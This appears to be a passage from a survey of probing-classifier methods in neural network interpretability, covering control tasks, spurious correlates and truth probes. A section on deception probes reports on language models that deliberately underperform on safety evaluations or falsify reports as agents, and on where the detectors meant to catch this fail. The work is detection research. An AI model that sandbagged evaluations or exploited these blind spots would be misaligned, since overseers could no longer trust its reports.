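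A conditional score also depends on how much the input reveals. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, which requires estimating how much the true effects vary between studies. A linear probe for the studies' total statistical weight added 0.58 to the baseline's R² on familiar data but only 0.31 on data with noisier measurements, so the representation seemed to have deteriorated.

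But the noisier data also made the quantity harder to estimate, even with the full input. Garg calls the best score from the baseline inputs the floor, the best score from the full input the ceiling, and the gap between them the headroom. The headroom for linear predictors fell from 0.62 to 0.33, so the representation supplied about 95 per cent of it in both cases. Garg could calculate exact floors and ceilings because the networks were artificial. With real data, a researcher has to estimate the ceiling, and an estimate that is too low makes the representation look better than it is.

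### Accuracy against complexity

All these measures reduce a representation to one number. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object that any such number depends on how one chooses to weigh accuracy against simplicity. In a variational code, for example, a researcher can favour almost any probe by changing the prior. Pimentel and colleagues instead train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a frontier. One representation is clearly better than another if its frontier is higher at every level of complexity.

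They measured complexity in two main ways. For linear probes, they used the nuclear norm, the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, which roughly measures the matrix's size. For MLP probes, they shuffled the labels token by token and recorded how many of the shuffled labels a probe of the same design could memorise in its training set.

In part-of-speech tagging, one-hot vectors surprisingly gave the highest accuracy in every language tested when the linear probes had to be very simple. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT at every level of probe complexity. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the task is too easy, because a look-up table alone tags 72 to 87 per cent of words correctly across their five languages.

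The one-hot representations succeeded partly because training adjusted them together with the probe, while the other representations stayed fixed. The nuclear norm is computed only on the probe's weight matrix, so the one-hot probes could learn a great deal about each word without becoming more complex by this measure.

Pimentel and colleagues then tested a harder task, predicting the parent of every word and scoring the resulting tree. They summarised each frontier by the area under it, using memorisation as the measure of complexity. In English the area was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also had the largest area in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where fastText had 0.27 and BERT 0.25.

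Plotting the curves still requires choosing a measure of complexity, and Pimentel and colleagues say that this choice affects how much linguistic structure a researcher finds. Computing the area under the curves also requires choosing the range of complexity to include. Pimentel and colleagues recommend publishing the area only alongside the curves.

### Recent uses

Several recent papers use the online code, which requires only training an ordinary probe repeatedly. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies it to the sound features that models of word formation encode. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses description length because ordinary probe scores depend heavily on the probe's settings.

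The paper on sound features reports compression, the uniform code's length divided by the online code's, to compare data sets of different sizes. This corrects for the number of labels, but not for how much more a probe can learn from a larger data set. In the example of 1,000 labels, the first 400 real labels take 210 bits to encode, a compression of 1.9. Over all 1,000, the same probe on the same representation has a compression of 3.7.

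*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the online code with control tasks to study Chronos, a time-series model. By its criterion, a good probe should compress the real labels but need at least roughly the uniform code length for the control labels. This is reasonable if the control shuffles labels example by example, but too strict if each word type keeps the same random label. Voita and Titov's probes compressed random labels of this second kind about 19-fold at ELMo's layer 0 and 11-fold at layer 1.

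Researchers have also used the online code outside probing. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning, which continues training the network itself, and stresses that the code's length depends on the learning algorithm. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses it to judge explanations that mark the parts of a text a model relied on.

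This recent work has mostly measured usable information to compare representations. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) tracks it across layers to find where a language model makes information from its prompt available for an answer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the conditional form to measure how much usable information one representation provides beyond what another does.

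*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) instead bounds the probe's contribution by calculating how much its parameters could memorise. If the parameters can hold at most P bits and the labels contain far more than P bits of incompressible information, the probe can't reach high accuracy by itself, even on its training data, so high accuracy would have to come from information already in the network. The argument holds only for labels that are incompressible given the input. Part-of-speech tags are highly compressible, since the online code needs only 173 kbits for 950,028 of them, even from context-free word vectors. A small probe could learn much of such a regular task by itself, and the bound wouldn't rule that out.

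## Properties that are encoded but not needed

A network can encode a property that could not have helped it on any training example. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained a network on data in which a property did not vary, and found that a probe could still detect the property.

### Control datasets

Their networks performed natural language inference, the task of determining whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, makes it false or leaves it open. For example, "The dog chased the cat" makes "An animal chased the cat" true. The MultiNLI collection has 392,702 such pairs for training.

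To make a control dataset for tense, Ravichander and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, which left 69,652. Since the tense is always the same, it can't help the network choose between the three answers. They made a second dataset with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and a third with only singular direct objects (43,178). A control dataset changes the network's training data, whereas Hewitt and Liang's control task changes the labels the probe learns.

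For comparison, Ravichander and colleagues trained the same networks on random samples of MultiNLI of equal size, in which the property varies. Each network had an encoder that turned a sentence into one vector. One encoder added up the word vectors. The other three used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, and took its last state, the average of its states, or the maximum of each activation. They then trained MLP probes with 200 hidden units on sentences with both values of the property. No target word appeared in both the probe's training and test data.

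The table gives the probes' accuracies in per cent for the averaged BiLSTM. Always guessing one label scores 50.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors, control data | Random word vectors, ordinary data | Random word vectors, control data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 | 63.75 | 63.07 |
| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 | 68.50 | 69.12 |
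| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 | 63.89 | 63.77 |

With pretrained word vectors, the probe scored lower on the control-trained encoder in ten of the twelve comparisons (four encoders, three properties). Over all twelve, it scored only 0.8 points lower on average, and never more than 2.6 points lower. Training on data where the property varies may therefore raise the score slightly, but it can't explain most of it.

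The control was imperfect. Ravichander and colleagues labelled the tense and number of each sentence with automatic rules, which agreed with Conneau and colleagues' labels only 88 to 89 per cent of the time, so the data probably included some present-tense pairs. They also controlled the tense of only the main verb. "He said he left" and "He said he is leaving" both have a past main verb, and a network may need the tense of the second verb to compare them. The experiment is good evidence that the encoders didn't need the tense of the main verb, but weaker evidence that they didn't need tense at all.

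### What the word vectors supply

The encoders in the first two columns of scores started from GloVe vectors pretrained on a large body of text, so a probe on them measures the combined results of that training and the encoder's own. To separate the two, Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders on all of MultiNLI, starting from either GloVe or random vectors. For the averaged BiLSTM, starting from random vectors lowered accuracy on inference from 70.05 to 63.33 per cent, and the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.48 to 61.40 per cent. About two thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing on tense had therefore come from GloVe.

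Ravichander and colleagues then repeated the control experiment with random vectors. The scores were much lower, but ordinary and control data again gave nearly the same results, as the last two columns show. A random vector contains no information about the tense of an unfamiliar verb, so the remaining 13 points above chance on tense probably came from other words in the sentence. They report no scores for an untrained encoder, so it is unclear whether training on inference contributed to those 13 points.

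### A letter inserted at random

Nobody knows exactly what a task with real sentences requires, so Ravichander and colleagues invented a task with strings of the letters a and b, in which the hypothesis follows from the premise if both begin with the same letter. In a random half of the strings, they inserted a c at a random position after the first letter. The c did not affect the answer.

The encoder, a BiLSTM with 200 units, learned the task perfectly. A classifier trained on its vectors could still detect whether a string contained a c with 90.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.2 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. This is a stricter test than the control datasets, which contained almost no present-tense main verbs and so gave the network no opportunity to learn to ignore tense. Here, the network was trained on 20,000 examples in which the presence of a c varied without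 affecting the answer.

In another version, both strings contained a c whenever the hypothesis followed, so the network could have solved the task by detecting the c alone. The classifier's accuracy was then 100 per cent, only ten points higher than when the c was useless for the task.

Smaller encoders kept less information about the irrelevant letter. When Ravichander and colleagues varied the encoder from 10 to 600 units, task accuracy stayed about the same, but the probe was less accurate on the smaller encoders. Probe size mattered less. Probes with one or two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 units all scored well above chance, and the bigger ones were not reliably better.

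### Why networks keep what they don't need

Training changes a network only to reduce its errors, and an irrelevant property causes no errors if the output ignores it. Suppose that the output of a simple network is

y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

where h₁ carries the information the task needs and h₂ carries the letter c. The rate at which the loss changes with h₂ is w₂ times the rate at which it changes with y. If w₂ is zero, the gradient leaves the weights that compute h₂ alone, and the c stays in the representation. If w₂ isn't zero, the c disturbs the answers, and training can remove the disturbance either by shrinking w₂ or by making h₂ depend less on the c. Once the product w₂h₂ is close to zero there is little left to correct, and h₂ may still carry a good deal of information about the letter. In a very small encoder the task may need h₂ for something else, which would explain the effect of size.

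If this account is right, training should weaken irrelevant properties without erasing them. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found this pattern in image classifiers. They made pictures that varied independently in shape, texture and colour. Even in an untrained AlexNet, a convolutional image network, a linear probe on the last convolutional layer could decode colour perfectly, and shape and texture well above chance. They then trained networks to classify one of the three features. Probes for the other two were less accurate than on the untrained network, but still above the chance level of 14.3 per cent.

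Ravichander and colleagues don't mention it, but their scores fit the same pattern. With GloVe vectors, all nine BiLSTM scores were lower after training on the whole of MultiNLI than after training on the smaller ordinary samples. The score for predicting the subject's number from the BiLSTM's last state, for example, was 71.82 per cent rather than 81.52. More training on inference seems to have removed some of the information that GloVe supplied.

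A network does not have to discard information to perform well. *i-RevNet* (2018) describes an image classifier whose exact input can be recovered from its last convolutional layer. The classifier was as accurate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, as ordinary networks with a similar number of layers.

A model can also encode information during training before it uses it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed the Pythia language models through training and found that a probe could decode whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the models' predictions reflected it.

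### Unrequested information in current models

Ravichander and colleagues' encoders were small and had a single task. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) looked for unneeded information in three open models of 7 to 11 billion parameters that accept images and text. They showed each model an image, asked whether it contained a certain object, and requested a one-word reply. They probed the activations from which the model produced the first token of its reply.

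Linear probes on the best layer detected whether a photograph contained a person with 93 to 94 per cent accuracy (chance was 50) when the question was about a different object. In artificial scenes of three to ten objects, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B estimated the number of objects other than the one the question was about with an average error of 0.60, compared with 2.00 for the baseline.

Some of this information reached the output. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The two main logits, for "yes" and "no", contained no information about the person. A probe was right 90 to 92 per cent of the time when it read several hundred of the highest logits, and 58 to 62 per cent of the time when it read only the top 20, which is all that many commercial interfaces show users.

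The claim that the property is not needed is weaker here than in the letter task. The user of a general-purpose model may ask about the person next, so training may reward encoding details that nobody has mentioned yet. But the model could attend to the image again when asked, so it wouldn't have to store the answer in the activations for "yes". These results also come from fairly small models, and larger ones may differ.

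### Needed information in places that don't matter

Even when a task requires some information, a network can encode it in units that it can do without. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) probed four image classifiers for the class of the image, which is what these networks have to output. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into 16 groups of equal size by each unit's average activity and how much more active it was for that class than for others. They trained a linear probe on each group, then set the group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

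The probes were most accurate on units that responded much more strongly to the class than to other images, or much more weakly. For most of these groups, removing the units barely affected the network. The exception was the group that was highly active and responded more strongly to the class than to other images. When Hayne and colleagues removed that group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer, "bookcase" fell by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of classes. In two of the four networks, removing some other groups also had a clear effect.

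The units the probes identified overlapped only partly with those the network depended on. But removing one group leaves fifteen others in the same layer, and several of them may carry the same information. If removing a group does no harm, the network can work without those units, but they may still contribute when they are present.

Language models show a similar mismatch. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into many features of the model's activations. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output in up to 27 per cent of cases. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed the output in 6 per cent of cases, and removing random features changed it in 1 per cent.

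### What a failed probe shows

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result "can be more meaningful than a positive one". They are right in one respect, because later layers can't use a property that is completely absent from what an earlier layer passes on, whereas they may or may not use one that is present. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly calls the failure of all attempted probes "strong (though defeasible) evidence" that the information is missing.

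The difficulty is in getting from a failed probe to a missing property, because the representation may hold the property in a form that this probe can't read. Ravichander and colleagues concede this in an appendix, and their own letter task illustrates it. They trained encoders to hide the random c from a classifier that was learning alongside them, and the classifier ended up no better than guessing. A separate classifier then read the c from the same encoders with at least 94.5 per cent accuracy. (The first classifier had a harder job than an ordinary probe, because the encoder kept changing to defeat it.)

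Linear probes sometimes do poorly because of how the labels are defined. In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs and turn over the discs they enclose. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) probed a language model trained only on lists of legal moves for the state of the board. Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty did poorly, and MLP probes did much better, so the network seemed to encode the board nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. On the same network, the best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent.

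The linear probe does poorly on black and white for the same reason it failed in the four-word example. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if that player is black and −1 if white. The disc is black when the product mt is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can read m or t, but it can't multiply them. Garg later confirmed that the 75 per cent didn't come from the network's tracking of turned discs. A linear probe for black and white did no better with the network's activations than a linear model that knew only where each player had placed discs. With the relabelled discs, the probe using the activations did 18 points better than the linear model.

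A low score also doesn't show that a part of the network is unimportant. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that was trained to count shapes in an image and keeps a separate vector for each patch of the image. In the middle layers, linear probes predicted the total count poorly from the vector of a single shape. Yet copying such a vector from an image with two shapes into the same place in an image with one changed the network's answer from one to two. In the last layers, the probes were over 90 per cent accurate, but copying the vectors did not change the answer. A researcher who trusted the probes would therefore have looked in the wrong layers, although the effect in the middle layers may be due to something other than the count, since copying transfers everything in a vector.

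In many language models, a property of the prompt can hardly be completely absent. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the last token's vector in a decoder-only transformer in principle determines every property that the prompt determines. A failed probe can then show only that the property is hard to extract. This is still informative if the probe has plenty of training data and is at least as powerful as the remaining layers, because those layers would probably fail too. A linear probe halfway up a deep network is much weaker than the layers above it, so its failure is little evidence of what they can use.

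## Probes that learn a correlated property

A successful probe can also mislead, because it may have learned a property that is only correlated with its target in the training data. Control tasks don't detect this, as the majority-tense example showed.

Suppose that a layer has two activations, (c, s). The probe's target is c, which is either 1 or −1. In all the training data s happens to equal 2c, so the probe sees only the points (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Many boundaries separate them. A maximum-margin probe picks the boundary that is farthest from the nearest training point, and a point's distance from the boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of the weight vector:

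weights (1, 0): distance = 1/1 = 1

weights (1, 2): distance = (1 × 1 + 2 × 2)/√5 = √5 ≈ 2.24

No other direction gives a greater distance, so the probe computes c + 2s. In the training data s = 2c, so the sum equals 5c. This always has the right sign, and the probe scores 100 per cent. In new data where s = −2c, the sum equals −3c, and the probe scores 0 per cent. A probe with weights (1, 0) would compute c alone and score 100 per cent on both.

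Minimising cross-entropy leads to the same direction. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies. If both weights start at zero, the weight on s therefore stays twice as large as the weight on c. The probe relies mostly on s merely because s has larger values.

### Neighbouring words in place of grammar

A word's grammatical properties correlate with the words around it. For example, a word between "the" and "is" is usually a noun. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested how much of this context can be recovered from a single word's vector. They trained MLP probes with 64 hidden units to predict which of 8,282 word types appeared one, two or three places away from a token.

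A probe on BERT's third layer identified the next word with 62.3 per cent accuracy, and one on the second layer identified the previous word with 51.2 per cent accuracy. The best accuracy was 24.2 per cent for words two places away and 14.7 per cent for words three places away. Probes on BERT's context-free layer 0 were 6 to 12 per cent accurate. Probes on ELMo's first contextual layer were about 44 per cent accurate for both the previous and next words.

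Kunz and Kuhlmann propose that researchers take as their null hypothesis the "context-only hypothesis" that a probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. They argue that comparisons with the usual baselines can't reject it. Context-free word vectors contain no information about the neighbouring words, so a probe could beat them by using that information alone. An untrained network does preserve this information, but perhaps in a form that is harder for a probe to use than a trained network's.

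The hypothesis offers another explanation for why probes for parts of speech do best on early layers and probes for syntactic relations do best on middle ones. Some researchers had compared this order to the stages of a traditional language-processing program. In BERT, a word's immediate neighbours were easiest to identify from layers 2 and 3, while words two or three places away were easiest to identify from layers 5 and 6. Part-of-speech probes may simply do best where the immediate neighbours are easiest to identify, and syntax probes where the wider context is.

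Kunz and Kuhlmann didn't show that any grammatical probe relies on the identities of neighbouring words, so their explanation remains only a possibility. Zhang and Bowman's results count against its simplest version, because their untrained networks revealed neighbouring words better than the trained ones did but supported less accurate tagging. Kunz and Kuhlmann could reply that a trained network may preserve the context in a more useful form, such as a word similar to the real neighbour. But a vector that records what kind of word comes next already encodes some grammar, so this version of the hypothesis is hard to distinguish from the opposing claim that the network encodes grammar.

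### Correlates that a probe doesn't need

In the example with c and s, s predicted the label as well as c did, but a probe may also use a less reliable correlate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when separate activations carry the target and the correlate, and the target's activations alone separate the labels perfectly. A maximum-margin probe still puts weight on the correlate if the correlate predicts the labels of the margin points, the examples closest to the boundary of the ideal probe.

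An invented training set has four examples, written as (c, s). The examples (1, 1) and (3, −1) are labelled positive, and (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) are labelled negative. The sign of c is right for all four, while the sign of s is right for only two, no better than guessing. A probe that uses c alone has its boundary 1 unit from (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the two points for which s has the right sign. Adding some positive weight on s moves the boundary away from these points and closer to the other two, which start 3 units away. The weights (1, 1) maximize the distance to the nearest point, leaving all four points 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 units from the boundary. This probe would misclassify a new positive example at (1, −2).

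The general proof works the same way. A small enough weight on the correlate moves the points nearest the boundary farther from it, without bringing any other point closer than the old margin. The result covers maximum-margin probes, which logistic regression approaches only as training on separable data continues indefinitely. Kumar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments without these assumptions.

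In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the main task was to decide whether one sentence from MultiNLI contradicts another, and the probe's target was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never", which often accompany contradictions. Two other experiments used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the target. Kumar and colleagues varied κ, the share of examples in which the main-task and target labels agree, from 0.5 (no correlation) upwards. If κ is 0.8, a probe that detects only the main-task label scores 80 per cent on the target.

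Researchers first trained a classifier for the main task on data in which the target never varied, so the target could not help it predict the main-task label. Then they trained a probe for the target, removed the direction the probe found from the representation, and repeated this many times. If the probes had detected only the target, these removals would not have reduced the classifier's accuracy. Instead, at every κ above 0.5, its accuracy fell to chance on MultiNLI and below 60 per cent on the tweets.

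Removing enough directions destroys any representation, so the collapse in accuracy alone is weak evidence. In an artificial task that varied the correlation between sentence length and the presence of a number word, accuracy fell to chance even with no correlation. But it fell faster when the correlation was stronger, as expected if the probes had been reading the main task's activations.

Kumar and colleagues also propose a more direct measure. It uses only examples that go against the correlation, and compares the probe with a clean probe, one trained on data in which the correlate never varies:

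spuriousness = |1 − (probe's accuracy ÷ clean probe's accuracy)|

In the example with c and s, the two accuracies on such examples are 0 and 100 per cent, so the spuriousness is 1. In the artificial task, the probes' spuriousness rose to nearly 1 in the early rounds of removal, whatever the value of κ. Calculating spuriousness requires labels for the correlate, so researchers can do it only for correlates that someone has already thought of.

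### Probes for truth

The same problem affects probes that are supposed to detect whether a language model represents a statement as true. An early attempt, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. It made most of the false ones by replacing the correct value with one from another row of a table, which turned "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" into "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

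They trained MLP probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning what true statements about one topic look like. On OPT-6.7b, a language model from Facebook, probes on the best layer averaged 71 per cent accuracy. The same kind of classifier scored 54 per cent on BERT's vectors.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table gives the probes' accuracies in per cent. In the columns marked "with negations", the training data included the original versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other subject.

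| Layer | Facts, plain | Facts, negated | Facts, negated, with negations | Companies, plain | Companies, negated | Companies, negated, with negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

Five of the six probes trained without negated statements did worse than guessing on them. A probe unaffected by "not" would give each negated statement the same answer as the original, and would be right on only about 17 per cent of the negated facts at the last layer. A probe that detected "true and contains no negation" would label every negated statement false and score about 50 per cent. The actual accuracy, 40.8 per cent, lies between the two, so neither shortcut alone explains it.

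Levinstein and Herrmann list many other properties that could have produced the high scores on plain statements, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online, or written in the style of Wikipedia. Better data can rule out some of these, but not all, because researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence, and those tend to be widely accepted and easy to check. The probe would be most useful on claims whose truth nobody knows, where these properties are most likely to differ from truth.

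Training without labels avoids this restriction but has a similar weakness. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that Burns and colleagues published in 2022, uses pairs made of a statement and its negation. If the probe outputs p⁺ for the statement and p⁻ for its negation, training minimises the average over all pairs of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term requires the two outputs to sum to one, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. A perfect truth probe has a loss of zero, but so does a probe that outputs 1 for every statement without "not" and 0 for every statement with it.

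On LLaMA 30b's last layer, Levinstein and Herrmann trained a probe whose output depended almost entirely on whether a statement was negated, not on whether it was true. Its average output was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy in telling true statements from false ones was 55.2 per cent. This happened even though they had rescaled the activations of plain and negated statements separately, as Burns and colleagues recommend.

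Later truth probes have done better. *Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was trained only on affirmative statements. The paper's own classifier reached 94 per cent accuracy on simple true and false statements and 95 per cent on more complex lies.

Truth probes can still fail when statements are reworded. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes on transformed copies of their test statements and concludes that the models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance to familiar text. If so, a probe's failure on unfamiliar wording doesn't prove that it learned a correlated property, because the network itself may represent truth less clearly for that wording.

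### Probes for deception

A model can state a falsehood by mistake, so a probe for truth isn't necessarily a probe for deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception directly. One training set paired instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other contained replies from simple role-playing scenarios. They fitted the probes by logistic regression and tested them in more realistic situations in which Llama-3.3-70B answers deceptively.

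In some tests, a model deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, so the probe nearly always ranked a deceptive reply above an honest one. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies. The researchers still judged the performance "insufficient as a robust defence".

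These are strong results, and the test situations differed much more from the training data than Azaria and Mitchell's held-out topics did. But the false positive rate was measured on chat unrelated to deception. Honest replies in a conversation about lying, or a fictional liar's speech in a story, are harder to classify because they have more in common with deceptive replies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that lie detectors can fail on role-play, and it also reports spurious correlations.

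Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, note that deception probes pick up spurious correlations and flag replies that aren't deceptive, even in straightforward scenarios. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in their probes' performance. A single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to specific kinds could have raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because it comes from choosing the best probe for each kind after seeing the results. Tests on synthetic data suggest that choosing in advance can also work when the kind of deception is known.

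A probe that transfers perfectly to new topics may still have learned a correlated property. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to separate honest answers from lies about 12 facts in one domain, such as geography, and tested it on facts from science and history. The AUROC was 1.000 for every combination of domains. But every domain used the same template to elicit the lies, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. The network also had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

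More varied training data can help considerably. Sachin Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Under standard training, the probes were fragile and seemed to do worse on larger models. When Kumar added training examples in a range of writing styles, the average AUROC on styles not in the training data rose to between 0.979 and 0.983 for the models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. The problem was narrow training data, not model size. This is good evidence that the retrained probes didn't rely on writing style, but not that they avoided shortcuts common to all the styles.

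A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases in practice, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while a practical detector has to work at one with very few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (October 2026) probed for falsification in records of Gemini models working as agents with software tools, and reported an AUROC of 0.979. But the probe caught only 56.8 per cent of the records with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, and only 18.9 per cent at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent.

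The activations in this test came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of what Gemini had done, so the probe can't have detected an intention to deceive within Gemini. It must have relied on something GLM represents about the records, which could be a mismatch between an agent's report and its actions or merely a typical way of writing false reports. Either would be useful for auditing, but neither would show that a network represents its own deception.

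### Breaking the correlation

Testing a probe on new data can show that it learned a correlated property only if the correlation changes in that data. In the example with c and s, the probe would still score 100 per cent on a million new examples with s = 2c. Azaria and Mitchell's held-out topics could have exposed a probe that had memorised facts about cities, but not one that relied on the sentences being affirmative, because the sentences in all six topics were. So researchers have to guess the correlate before they can choose a useful test set.

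Researchers can also add matched pairs to the training data that differ in the suspected correlate but not in the target. If the example's training data also contained (1, −2) and (−1, 2), any weight on s would bring two of the four points closer to the boundary, so the maximum-margin probe would have weights (1, 0). Similarly, for the main classifier, Kumar and colleagues recommend rewriting training texts to change the unwanted property while keeping the rest of the meaning the same. They caution that the success of this method depends on how varied the rewritten texts are.

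Real pairs usually differ in more than the property being probed. A statement and its negation differ in truth but also in the word "not", and Contrast-Consistent Search learned to detect that word. An honest and a deceptive reply may also differ in the instruction that produced them. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements about one of two subjects to the training data, accuracy on negated statements about the other rose to at most 62.9 per cent.

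### Measuring what the correlates explain

Researchers who can't remove the correlates can try to measure how well a classifier does with them alone. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) applies this to a probe for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a language model has seen a test's questions during training. The probe learns to separate the suspect questions from reference questions that the model is unlikely to have seen, and it will use any difference between the two sets. In many studies the reference texts are newer, so their topics and style differ too. Das and colleagues had already shown that a classifier can separate the two groups well on several such data sets without using the model.

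Braun's ideal reference set is so similar to the suspect set that nobody could tell from a question's text which set it came from. Randomly assigning questions to the two sets before training achieves this exactly, but only the people who train the model can do it. Otherwise, Braun requires comparing the probe with the strongest possible classifier built from the surface differences. The probe must also read the activations before the answer appears. Afterwards, it might detect only that the model answers the suspect questions correctly, which is the effect contamination is supposed to explain.

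Surface differences are easier to read from some layers than others, so subtracting the same baseline score from every layer isn't enough. When Braun compared older with newer texts, baseline accuracy varied by up to 29.1 points across layers. The method therefore uses a placebo comparison to estimate a baseline for each layer.

The corrected method worked in simulations but not on real models. In four audits, Braun re-estimated the correction with different random splits of the data and found that it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the significance test had allowed for. Including this extra variation raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The method also failed to detect contamination in models that researchers had deliberately contaminated, so its other negative results are little evidence that a model is clean.

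In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) deal with correlated properties by reversing the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the activations from several properties at once. They leave out one property, refit the regression and measure how much the unexplained variance, 1 − R², increases. If word identity accounted for everything that grammatical labels explain about the activations, leaving out the labels would not increase the unexplained variance.

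Leaving out the syntactic properties increased the unexplained variance in both BERT and wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech, though leaving out the words increased it more. Shen and colleagues conclude that correlation with words doesn't fully explain why syntax is decodable. That conclusion holds for the word itself, which they represented with a fastText vector. But they included no features for the neighbouring words, so some of the variance attributed to the syntactic labels may be due to those words, and the results don't rule out the context-only hypothesis.

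Encoding probes can also show that the property that is easiest to decode isn't the one that shapes the activations most. On the basic version of wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, yet speech sounds contributed more to predicting the activations. In a version that Shen and colleagues trained further to identify speakers, the top layers encoded almost nothing but the speaker, but an ordinary probe still decoded speech sounds better than the majority baseline.

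The results depend on which properties the researcher includes and how many numbers describe each one, and a linear regression can miss nonlinear encodings. The method also cannot separate c from s in the two-activation example. Since s always equals 2c there, leaving out either property makes no difference as long as the other remains. The researcher still needs data in which s does not always equal 2c.

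## Testing whether the network uses what a probe finds

Even a probe that has learned exactly the right property can't show that the network uses it, because networks also encode information that they don't use. To test for use, researchers change the activations partway through a run, let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with that of an unchanged run. They use a trained probe to choose the change.

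### Removal and steering

Take a linear probe with two labels, and let w be the first label's row of weights minus the second's. The first label's score exceeds the second's by w·h plus a constant, where w·h is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights in w. Removal projects the activations off this direction:

h′ = h − (w·h)w/|w|²

Here |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. After removal, w·h′ is zero for every input, so the probe gives every input the same label. Steering moves the activations along the direction instead:

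h′ = h + aw

This changes the difference between the two scores by a|w|², so the researcher can choose a to produce any reading.

The invented noun and verb probe from the first section has w = (3, −2). It gives the token of "dog" at (1.5, 0.5) a noun score 3 points above its verb score. Removal moves the token to (0.69, 1.04), where the probe can't distinguish it from any other word treated the same way. Steering with a = −6/13 moves it to (0.12, 1.42), where the verb score is 3 points higher. In a real network, the researcher would then check whether the later layers treat "dog" as a verb. An MLP probe has no single direction w, so researchers follow its gradient, the direction in which the probe's output changes fastest at that point.

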